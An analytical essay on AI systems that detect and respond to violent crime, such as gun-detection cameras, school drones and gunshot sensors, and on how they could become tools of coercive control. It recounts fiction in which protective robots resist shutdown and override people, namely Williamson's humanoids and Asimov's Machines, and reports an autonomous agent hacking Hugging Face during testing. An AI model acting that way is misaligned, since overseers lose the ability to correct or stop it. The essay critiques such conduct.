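# AI systems that protect people from violent crime, and how to keep them from becoming instruments of coercive control

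## What a protective AI system does, and what coercive control means

A protective AI system uses artificial intelligence to detect violence or threats against people, and then starts or carries out a response. The response can range from a message to a guard to physical force. Some American schools already use camera software to detect guns and microphones to detect gunfire. Police forces own drones and robots, and chatbot companies screen conversations for threats. An operator is the organization, such as a school, police force or company, that runs a protective AI system and can give it orders. An intervention is any action meant to stop or lessen an attack, including an alert.

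Cameras that find a gunman in a corridor can also follow a pupil, an employee or a political opponent through the day, and a machine strong enough to stop an attacker can force other people to do what its operator wants. Researchers on domestic abuse use the term "coercive control" for one person governing another's daily life through surveillance, threats and restrictions. With some care, the term can also describe what a state, a company or even a machine might do to people.

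### Five steps from sensor to record

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a machine can take over from a person into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. They meant designers to decide separately how far to automate each function. A protective system performs all four when it senses, judges whether there is an attack, chooses a response and acts. It needs a fifth step, keeping a record, because somebody will later have to establish what the sensors picked up, who ordered what, and whether the response was right.

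Suppose a school has cameras in its corridors, an alarm that staff can set off from their phones, and small drones in boxes indoors. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a similar system at Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. A teacher who sees a boy with a rifle and presses the alarm is doing the sensing, which a camera could also do. A person or program must then judge whether the object is a real rifle or a stage prop, and whether the boy is attacking anyone. The choice of response ranges from locking doors and calling the police to speaking to the boy over a loudspeaker or sending a drone at him. Acting means locking the doors and launching the drone. The record should hold the video, the time of the alarm and the name of whoever launched the drone.

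An error at one step carries over to the next. In October 2025, an AI system in Baltimore mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (Branch, 2025) recounts how armed officers acted on that mistake, handcuffing a student at gunpoint and forcing him to his knees before they noticed the crumpled bag. Parasuraman and colleagues had cautioned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. A school that installs gun-detection software, for example, also takes on the work of responding to its alerts.

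### Tests for the judgement and for the response

Anyone who relies on a detector needs to know the base rate, the false alarm rate and the precision. The base rate is how common the target is among everything examined. If one schoolbag in a million holds a gun, the base rate is one in a million. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, such as one harmless bag in a thousand. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If guards search fifty flagged bags and find one gun, precision is 2%. When guns are rare, nearly every alert can be wrong even if the detector seldom flags a harmless bag, so a low false alarm rate does not imply high precision.

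The use of force has its own tests, drawn from the law of self-defence and policing. Imminence means that the harm is about to happen, as when a boy raises a rifle in a school corridor. Having written last month that he hates the school would not be enough. Necessity means that nothing milder would stop the harm, so pepper gel is unnecessary if a locked door keeps the boy away from everyone. Proportionality means that the force is not excessive for the harm it prevents. Ramming a student with a drone at speed to stop him from throwing a punch is disproportionate, even if nothing else would have stopped the punch.

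Sellers often describe pepper gel and similar means as non-lethal. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recommends "less lethal" instead, because lethality depends on use as well as design. A household hammer can kill, for example, and almost no design choice by its maker could rule that out. Less-lethal force is therefore force that is designed not to kill but can still injure or kill. This matters for proportionality, because an operator cannot treat a drone's spray as harmless merely because its makers meant it to be. Such force is usually meant to incapacitate, which means to make a person physically unable to continue an attack.

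### Who decides

A person may decide each of a system's actions, be able to veto them, or have no say. These levels of control are usually described in terms of a "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the term as early as 1965, in M.J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA, and cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on military robots for definitions. With a human "in the loop", the robot delivers force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects targets and delivers force with no human input. In the school, a human would be in the loop if a pilot fired the pepper gel herself, on the loop if the drone fired after five seconds unless a supervisor stopped it, and out of the loop if the drone fired with no human input.

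DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, wants the Pentagon to give these labels up, partly because whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of managing its speed. The same ambiguity would arise in a protective system if the teacher's alarm released drones that then acted by themselves. A person would have made the decision if the alarm counts as part of it, but not if only the firing counts. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, takes the stricter view that a human who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

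He also objects that the labels set no threshold for the quality of the human part, so someone who clicks "approve" without looking still counts as in the loop. His own standard is "meaningful human control", which designers and commanders would establish in various ways at several stages. The labels are still useful for a protective system if one applies them separately to each of the five steps, above all to the step at which force begins. Otherwise, a statement that a system "has a human in the loop" gives almost no information.

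Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that events will often move too fast for a human to veto an action in time. Five seconds is not long to look at a picture, understand it and object. An off switch does not amount to a veto either. Reitinger's *Warfare* classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area as out of the loop, because once active it selects and engages targets alone, even though a commander turns it on and could turn it off. This reasoning fits the test that, according to ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross share, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* specifies the absence of "contemporaneous" human input, which is a useful qualifier because somebody always built the machine and switched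 it on beforehand.

### What already runs without a person

The Sheridan School District, near Denver, has the nearest thing to a complete system that works without a person. ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns* describes how microphones there detect a gunshot, which triggers a lockdown, recorded instructions inside and outside the building, and an alert telling the police where the shot came from. The lockdown and the messages take about three seconds, and nobody approves them. Dispatchers also receive a count of the shots, which could at least be used in a record. In *SDS Indoor Gunshot Detection System*, NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, lists a similar detector with add-on modules for alarms, door control and police dispatch.

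By a generous count, then, a deployed system does go through all five steps by itself, but it exercises little judgement. It detects a gunshot without identifying who is attacking whom, and police officers set it off with blanks during drills there. The district chose the response in advance. The system has no weapon and applies no force to the attacker, but it can confine a great many of the people it protects. ASIS International reports that the system cannot tell the district's buildings apart, so one shot locks down every site, and that students must wait for an officer because the district trains them to open the door only to the police. The district regards the lockdown of every site as a glitch and wants it fixed.

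Camera systems tend to have a person do the judging. One district in New Jersey uses ZeroEyes, software that scans video for visible firearms. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* describes a team of military and police veterans who check each image, after which the alert goes out within three to five seconds and the lockdown follows automatically. Education Week (2025) found similar checks at two other companies, VOLT and Omnilert, though Omnilert also lets school staff do the checking. VOLT's chief executive spoke of a "split-second decision", so it is unclear how much the human check adds.

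People are even more closely involved when a system uses force. Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) reports that human pilots in Texas fly the school drones, and that the head of the company told AFP that AI does not operate them. An operator also steers the New York police's tactical robots, according to NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026).

The exception, at least as advertised, is PaintCam Eve, a home security camera from a Slovenian start-up. Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera* describes a promotional film in which the device warns a stranger, counts down five seconds and shoots him in the chest with a paintball. The makers also offer tear gas pellets. Shandil (2025) saw the camera presented at the CES trade show in January 2025 (*Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders*), but there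 appears to be no public evidence that any customer has received one.

So no publicly documented system in civilian use both completes the five steps and uses force on a person without first asking a human for approval. The obstacle is hardly technical, since Core77 notes that PaintCam's owner can set it to fire by itself or to ask first through a phone. If the degree of human involvement is a setting, it matters a great deal who is allowed to change it.

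### Coercive control, from the household outwards

Evan Stark popularized the term in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. Stark, who had founded one of the first shelters for battered women in the United States, argued that courts and police misunderstood abuse because they looked for injuries. Each assault may be minor, and they miss a pattern in which a man logs what his partner eats and sets rules for her dress, speech, sexual activity and work. Stark likened this pattern to hostage-taking and called it a "liberty crime" because its main harm is the loss of freedom. In *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020) point out that the concept appears in earlier work by Dobash and Dobash (1979) and by Schechter (1982).

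According to Stark's *Coercive control as a framework for responding to male partner abuse*, the British Home Office adopted a definition of domestic abuse as coercive control in 2012. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made it an offence in England and Wales to control or coerce a partner, former partner or relative "repeatedly or continuously", with a serious effect that the offender knows of or ought to know of. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her usual day-to-day activities. The maximum sentence is five years. The safeguarding guidance *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship* distinguishes controlling behaviour, which isolates a person and regulates her daily life, from coercive behaviour, which uses assault, threats and humiliation to frighten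 or punish.

The Act also provides a defence for an accused person who believed he was acting in the other person's best interests, but only if his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. The defence is unavailable where the behaviour made the other person fear violence. Nearly every operator of a protective system will be able to claim good intentions, so by analogy the main test is whether the operator's behaviour is reasonable, which other people must assess.

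Applying the term "coercive control" to a school or a government can only be an analogy, because the offence requires a personal connection, and these institutions have none with the people they watch. An abusive partner also knows his victim's fears and shares her home, which few officials do. And states coerce people lawfully every day, so a term that covered every arrest and every speed camera would be too broad to be useful. These are good reasons to keep the term narrow, and the statute's wording suggests how. Coercive control begins when watching, threats and restrictions combine, repeatedly or continuously, to govern how someone lives. A single intervention, such as a drone stopping a gunman, does not meet that definition.

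Within those limits, the extension seems sound because the methods are similar. *Controlling or coercive behaviour*, guidance for people who safeguard adults in Hertfordshire, lists doorbell cameras, which people buy for security, and hacked smart speakers among the tools abusers use to monitor their victims. An employer who tracks workers' every movement and threatens dismissal, or a government that does the same to dissidents and threatens prison, uses similar methods on more people.

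Machines are the most disputable kind of controlling party. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as having computational, social and legal agency, though most still see them only as tools. He discusses how these agents interact with each other, for example by colluding over prices, and gives no case of a machine ruling people. Still, a person whom a machine watches and confines loses the same freedom whether or not anyone intended it. A protective system that nobody could redirect or stop would be a controlling party for practical purposes, regardless of whether it has a will.

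### Five questions that separate protection from control

An assessment of any such system should start with whom it watches. A microphone that reacts only to gunfire monitors people very little until a gun goes off, whereas cameras with facial recognition can follow everybody all day. Watching fewer people does not always make a system safer, because an abusive partner wants to monitor just one person.

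Protective systems also differ in purpose. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) considers the use of robots in four police functions: first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. A robot bought for one function may be capable of another. Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to purposes other than those it was approved for, as when a school installs cameras to protect against gunmen and then uses them to catch pupils who skip lessons.

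PaintCam's promotional film illustrates, surely by accident, the question of who can give orders. A daughter waves frantically at the camera to stop it from shooting her boyfriend, and her father, watching on his phone, lets the young man pass. The scene, which Popular Science treats as comedy, shows one family member deciding which of another's visitors a machine will shoot. That is uncomfortably close to what Stark described.

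Can the person affected contest what the system did? The Baltimore student would need a hearing from someone other than the body that raised the alarm. He would also need access to the record, the fifth step, because without it he would have little evidence.

The last question is whether the system can be switched off, and by whom. Access to the switch must be restricted, because an attacker who reached it could disable the protection. In Sheridan, arriving responders carry key cards that lift the lockdown, but students inside don't have them. That is tolerable for an hour, with police on the way. If only the party that benefits from the surveillance could switch the system off, or if nobody could, the people inside would depend on that party's goodwill for as long as the system ran.

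## Deciding whether such a system should intervene at all

Even if a protective system works tolerably well and its operator means no harm, someone must still decide whether it should intervene in violence between people at all, or leave that to bystanders and the police. That decision depends largely on what the system is allowed to treat as a reason to act.

### Rescue, defence and the first five minutes

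Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if his clothes get muddy. Many people accept a duty of this kind, and Germany and France punish those who withhold easy help in an emergency. English law generally does not, unless there is a special relationship, such as that of a parent to a child or a school to its pupils. A machine presumably has no duties, but its operator may. If a system that stops gunmen really is cheap and really works, a school that could install it and doesn't is in much the same position as the man who walks past the pond.

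However, the man at the pond has already seen the child, and nobody expects him to patrol the district's other ponds. As most people understand it, the duty is to respond to emergencies one comes across, and it does not by itself justify watching everybody to find more. Singer would go further, since he denied that distance matters morally, but a duty without such limits soon becomes very demanding.

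People also have a right to defend others. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets any person use reasonable force to prevent crime. If an attacker cannot object when a teacher tackles him, it is hard to see why he could object when a machine does the same thing with the same force.

A system that responds only to calls is of little use to victims who cannot call for help. A person being strangled cannot speak, a small child may not know who to call, and an abusive partner may have taken the victim's phone.

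A machine already on the scene can also act before police arrive. The FBI examined 160 active shooter incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and could establish the duration of 63. Of these, 44 were over within five minutes, and 23 within two. Even a fast police force will arrive too late for many attacks of this kind, so whatever stops them has to be there already. In 21 of the 160 incidents, unarmed civilians restrained the attacker. These figures support having protection on the spot, which could be a drone, a good lock or a brave caretaker. But active shootings are a very small part of violent crime, much of which happens in homes, where few people would want a camera.

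### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

A far more ambitious case for intervention is based on the risk of catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. In the paper's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

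Bostrom argues that any large population contains an "apocalyptic residual", people who would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Censorship would at best buy time, and nobody can withdraw glass and batteries from circulation. He concludes that a state would have to stop every attempt while it is still in preparation, by monitoring its citizens closely enough to notice anyone who begins.

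Bostrom described a possible version of this, which he called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and relays anything suspicious to an official, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. He added that it would probably save money overall, because many forms of crime would nearly vanish, along with much of the cost of police, courts and prisons.

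Bostrom warned that it could be too late to start building such a system once a black ball appears, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He therefore considered building it in advance and keeping it on standby, though he admitted that even an idle system could make oppression more likely. He also acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. He did not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

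*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. He estimated that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology, and for some technologies one would be enough. The essay's more promising objection questions whether we must assume that technological development will continue. Bostrom himself favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but doubts that this would be enough where destruction stays easier than defence for a long time.

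Bostrom wrote that mass surveillance may be necessary against technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, and he restricted it to suppressing acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. His defenders complain that critics overstate this claim. One reader, commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, insists that he called mass surveillance necessary only if a biological technology emerged that let a single malicious user kill billions. That reading is slightly too narrow, but the reader is right that the claim is conditional.

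The condition matters because ordinary violent crime does not meet it. Bostrom's case for near-total surveillance depends on the possibility that a single missed attempt could be ruinous, which is not true of stabbings. A system that stopped a third of stabbings would be well worth having, and it would not need to watch everyone. Without the risk of catastrophe, the only remaining benefits are the expected savings on crime and policing, which have to be weighed against the loss of freedom like any other public benefit.

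### Borrowed authority and innocent people

A police officer's power to use force comes from the law, and a bystander's comes from the right of one person to protect another, but a machine has neither the legal power nor the right. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) points out that AI agents lack legal personhood, even though they can already do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. So if a machine may use force at all, it must be acting on someone else's permission to use force.

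An American case about a much simpler machine shows how far this objection goes. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a thief wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an unoccupied farmhouse, because the owners could not do through a device what they could not lawfully have done in person. But the court also approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that such a device could be justified against an intruder who was committing a violent felony or endangering human life. The lack of authority therefore rules out a machine that uses force on its own account, but not one that does only what its operator could lawfully have done on the spot. Somebody must still make sure that the facts would have allowed the operator to act.

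Errors are a separate worry, since they fall mostly on people who threatened nobody. The student handcuffed in Baltimore over a bag of crisps was frightened and no safer for it. Human rescuers also make mistakes, so error alone cannot decide whether a system should intervene. Errors that recur across many systems are more troubling. Kolt expects that AI agents used to write and interpret law will rest on a handful of underlying models, so that one model's quirks will appear in many agents at once. The same would apply to detectors. A popular product could mistake crisps for a pistol in every school that buys it, whereas a guard's mistake is confined to one school.

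How many innocent people a protective system may disturb for each attacker it stops depends on the danger and on what happens to those wrongly flagged. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Both positions make sense because they concern different dangers. A hundred mistaken glances from a guard are a nuisance, but a hundred mistaken arrests at gunpoint would be a scandal and would probably lead to a death eventually.

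### Why it can be good that some offenders get away

Police forces have never been able to detect every offence. Kolt argues that AI agents could change this and make "perfect enforcement" possible, with even the most minor infractions discovered and penalized. He sees two main losses. People could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and those who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before anyone had heard them.

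The claim about civil disobedience needs some refinement, because many who practise it want to be caught. Public disobedience can survive a system that detects every offence, but not one that makes the offence impossible. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest set off the boycott that helped to end segregation on the city's buses. If the police had detected every such refusal, they would only have made more arrests. A bus that could physically keep her out of the seat would have done much more damage to her cause, because there would have been no refusal and no arrest to protest against.

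Quiet disobedience is more fragile, because detection alone can end it. People often learn that a law is foolish by knowing others who break it and harm nobody. Sex between two men was a crime in Texas until 2003. If the police had detected every offence, few gay couples could have lived there in peace long enough to change their neighbours' minds.

These two points make a strong case for imperfect enforcement of laws about how people live, speak and assemble, but a weak one for laws against serious violence. Leaving stabbings unpunished does not teach a society that stabbing is acceptable. Defensive violence is an awkward exception. A victim who fights back, or a crowd that resists a brutal police officer, also uses violence, so a machine that suppressed all violence alike would help whoever had the upper hand when it arrived.

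### How a duty to prevent harm grows

The best-known rule for protective machines is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". A robot can always obey the ban on injuring people by doing nothing, but the clause about inaction gives it a task that never ends, because somebody is always about to come to harm.

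Asimov described this difficulty in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which scientists have to work for short periods near a source of radiation and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The managers order some robots without the clause that forbids them to let humans come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to, since gravity and not the robot would injure him. Her objection is sound, but it can be met without restoring the whole clause, by giving the robot a duty to avert dangers it has itself created. English criminal law holds people to much the same duty.

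In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines run the world's economy, and some people who oppose them suffer small career setbacks. Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are responsible. They have come to apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and because humanity would suffer without them, they protect their own position against critics. They do this without orders, because they have a duty to prevent harm and believe, perhaps even correctly, that they are indispensable.

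Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) takes this reasoning to its extreme. His humanoids are robots built "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in an American town offering free help, and soon forbid people to drive or handle sharp tools because they could get hurt. They also count unhappiness as harm, and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discoveries contributed to a terrible war, and put their control centre beyond human reach so that nobody could corrupt it. He tries to destroy it and fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain so that he no longer wants to.

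Williamson's story can show which assumptions lead to a bad result, though it is not evidence of how real machines will behave. His humanoids guard people against every kind of harm, including harms that people choose to risk. They ignore refusals, despite the word "obey" in their directive, and nobody can switch them off. They meet every element of coercive control except malice, which the English offence does not require either. A protective system would have none of these features if it acted only against violent attacks, the people it protects could refuse it, and an accountable body could stop it. The danger is that people will relax these limits one by one, each time to protect someone who would otherwise have been hurt.

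### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had to decide how far those models should act on their own to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among the headings of an earlier 2025 edition. This instruction resembled Asimov's inaction clause but was narrower. The model could offer safety advice in the conversation, but was never to take independent action without explicit authorization, because it would usually be working from incomplete or unverified information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

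On 29 October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new text, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. It must also support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

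Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the everyday example of a model that books a business trip under an agreed budget and must stay within it, even if going over would serve the traveller's interests. But according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, which it published after disclosing that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

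Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches a similar position by another route. It lists a few "hard constraints", things Claude must never do, such as help make weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict Claude's own conduct, as Asimov's ban on injuring humans does for robots, but they include no equivalent of his clause against allowing harm through inaction. Claude must never assist a biological attack, but the constraint does not direct it to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic points out that a model can always satisfy every constraint at once by declining to act, whereas duties to prevent different harms could conflict.

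The constitution also puts many limits on intervening against harms that nobody has asked Claude to address. For now, these limits cover reporting people to outsiders without authorization. Claude often cannot verify what it is told or see the wider situation, and people may deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they tend to repeat the same mistake. Anthropic accepts that Claude's restraint will have downsides, and that a constraint may be wrong in a particular case.

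Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among these hard constraints, and suggests that this duty could have a special section that takes precedence over the rest. Such a rule would cover the model's own conduct. The model could obey the law without enforcing it on others, as most citizens do.

The developers' rules do not forbid protective systems. A model that locks a school's doors after a gunshot is not acting unilaterally if the school instructed it to do so. The rules do forbid a general-purpose assistant from deciding on its own to act as a guardian. But two of the reasons for the rules, unreliable information and mistakes repeated across many copies, apply equally to a fully authorized system and are good grounds for limiting what it is authorized to do.

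### Four possible mandates

The most cautious mandate would let a system act only when a victim asks. Its authority would then be clear, because victims have a right to defend themselves and may ask for help doing so. The system would not need to watch anyone before the request, and Williamson's humanoids could not impose their protection on people who had not asked for it. Some errors would remain, since people can call for help by accident or out of spite, and an attacker can claim to be the victim. The serious weakness is that the system would not protect people who cannot call for help, including some of those in the greatest danger.

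Requests made in advance would help a little. A woman whose former partner has threatened her might ask for a detector in her hallway and agree beforehand to what it may do. But he might get in and force her to cancel it. OpenAI's new Model Spec covers a more innocent case, in which a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later wants a lava cake. As thezvi describes it, the model checks with her and obeys if she expressly overrides her earlier instruction. He would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI's rule seems fine for cake, but a protective system that a frightened person could cancel at once would fail her when she needed it. A delay, or a second person who must confirm the cancellation, would be better, so long as she could still leave the arrangement when she was safe.

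A system could instead stop attacks in progress without waiting for a request. The arguments for intervention are strongest here, because the harm is happening, the victim would nearly always want help, and anyone nearby would be entitled to give it. *Katko* suggests that even an unattended device may sometimes be justified in this situation. Society would also lose little useful disobedience. The objection from error still applies, because a stage fight can look like a real one and a victim who hits back can look like an attacker. That is a reason to begin with measures that do little damage when used by mistake, such as an alarm or a call to a guard, and to require much better evidence before using any force. The mandate must also end when the attack does, because a machine that kept following a man for a punch he threw an hour ago would no longer be defending anybody.

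Acting on predictions is much harder to defend. If a system forecasts that a man will attack his neighbour next month, nobody has a right to use force against him today, because the harm is not imminent and he may change his mind. The advance warning that makes the forecast valuable also makes force unnecessary, because it leaves time for a conversation, an offer of help or an ordinary police inquiry. Bostrom mentioned a policy of locking people up when "unreliable indicators" put the chance that they would attempt to destroy a city above 1%. Even if those indicators were accurate, as many as 99 of every 100 people detained near that threshold would never have made the attempt. One can imagine accepting this to save a city, but doing it to prevent an assault would be monstrous.

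Bostrom's Panopticon mostly looks for people who have begun to prepare an attack. Preparation is conduct that a witness can describe and a suspect can dispute, unlike a predictive score. Detecting someone assembling a bomb would be much closer to stopping an attack in progress than to forecasting one. Predictions can still justify modest steps, such as offering the likely victim a better lock, but they do not justify force.

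The broadest mandate would be to enforce all laws. Its one real attraction is that machines might treat everyone alike, whereas police officers have to choose whom to stop and sometimes choose unfairly. But Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually receive discretion over which laws to enforce and against whom, and the unfairness could then return in a form that is harder to see. The duty to rescue does not support this mandate, because most laws have nothing to do with saving anyone from violence.

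Perfect enforcement would also make existing laws harsher without any vote. In a 1968 analysis of crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker treated deterrence as depending on both the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it. If police catch one speeding trip in a hundred and fine the driver $200, each speeding trip costs $2 on average. If cameras catch every trip, the average rises to $200, even though the law has not changed. A legislature could correct this by cutting the fines. But people who break a bad law without harming anyone give others a reason to repeal it, and a legislature could not so easily replace them if perfect enforcement stopped them.

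## Establishing that an attack is under way

To stop an attack in progress, a protective system needs good evidence that one is happening. That evidence may be an alarm, a call to the police, a bang picked up by a microphone, or a shape that software flags in a camera image. Ideally, someone checks it before anyone acts, because each of these sources measures something slightly different from an attack. Live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, may show who a man is but not what he is doing. A prediction that he will turn violent is not evidence that he is attacking someone now.

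### Alarms and emergency calls

A frightened person with a phone often knows things that no sensor could detect, such as that the man at the door is under a court order to stay away, or that the two boys wrestling on the grass are brothers. A staff alarm shows only that somebody pressed it and perhaps where.

People who report an attack can be mistaken, and some lie. "Swatting" means making a hoax report of violence to send armed police to someone's address. In 2017, a hoax call brought police to a house in Wichita, Kansas, where an officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who had no part in the dispute behind the call.

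Even when a caller is accurate, the most important details may not reach the officers. In November 2014, a man told an emergency operator in Cleveland, Ohio, that someone was pointing a gun at people in a park, but that the gun was "probably fake" and its owner was probably a juvenile. The dispatcher passed on neither remark, and an officer shot Tamir Rice, who was twelve and had a replica, within seconds of arriving. A system that forwarded the caller's own words would have given the officers both details.

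Many attacks produce no emergency call. *The Geography, Incidence, and Underreporting of Gun Violence* (Carr and Doleac, 2016) compared gunshot sensor data from Washington with emergency calls and found that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to a call reporting shots. The true share may be higher, because any fireworks the sensors mistook for gunfire would have counted as unreported shootings.

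### Microphones that listen for gunfire

Outdoor gunshot sensors locate a bang by comparing when it reached different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up the bang a second before another, the source is about 340 metres closer to the first. That puts the source somewhere along a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should be where the two cross. Echoes off buildings can distort the timing. Software must also distinguish gunshots from fireworks and backfiring engines, which is difficult because they sound much the same. In ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, the company's staff also listen to the recordings before alerting the police.

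Indoor sensors can also use light. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) describes ceiling units that analyse sound and infrared to detect the noise of gunfire or the muzzle flash. The flash helps distinguish a gunshot from a slammed door, which can sound similar. Some units also react to breaking glass, raised voices or words such as "help". These could reveal attacks without guns, but they would also monitor pupils' conversations.

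Even a perfect gunshot sensor detects an attack only after the first shot, and it misses every stabbing and beating.

Field accuracy is hard to establish because nobody has a complete list of the shots fired in a city. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined about 50,000 alerts over 17 months that ShotSpotter had classed as probable gunfire. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of their responses. The system's precision was probably higher, since a gunman may drive away and leave no casings that an officer can find in the dark, but the data do not show by how much. The inspector general also found that some officers cited the number of past alerts in an area to explain why they had stopped somebody, so an alert that leads to no evidence can still affect people who live nearby.

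### Cameras that look for weapons and fights

Weapon-detection software learns from labelled pictures what guns look like, then scores objects in live video by how closely they match. Somebody sets the score at which it sends an alert. A lower setting catches more guns but also causes more false alarms from objects such as phones and crisp packets. The software measures only how much visible objects look like guns, so a pistol in a rucksack produces no alert until its owner takes it out, which may be seconds before he fires.

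The software can also miss a gun in the open. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria. The school used Omnilert, which later mistook a crisp packet for a gun in Baltimore County. The system did not detect the weapon, and the district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras.

Metal detectors can find hidden weapons, but only at the door, and a detection shows that someone has a weapon, not that an attack is under way. The Maryland Center for School Safety reports that walk-through models with AI cost districts about $100,000 each and that every lane needs at least two staff. Video software costs about $3,000 per school, plus $100 to $300 a year for each camera. In 2025, six of Maryland's 24 school districts were considering video software, and none were considering the AI walk-through detectors. The centre warns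 that no system it covers is fully accurate and that a person must verify every alert. Schools that buy the cheaper video software therefore still have to pay staff to check its alerts, and most districts named staffing as their main obstacle.

Software that looks for violent movement has a harder task, because a single frame of a punch can look like a frame of a dance. It has to follow bodies over time, and it can still confuse a play fight with a real one. It can also miss a strangling, in which nobody moves much. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 kinds of event that a patrol robot's camera should notice, compiled with the help of American police. The researchers filmed 20 patrol videos with 22 actors, shooting half of the videos at night. Their tool's F1 score was 15% higher overall than that of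 Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, and 23% higher at night. F1 combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events found. The police and other professionals who tried the tool said it reduced their workload, but they worried about false alarms. The staged videos cannot show how common false alarms would be on a normal patrol, where far fewer incidents occur.

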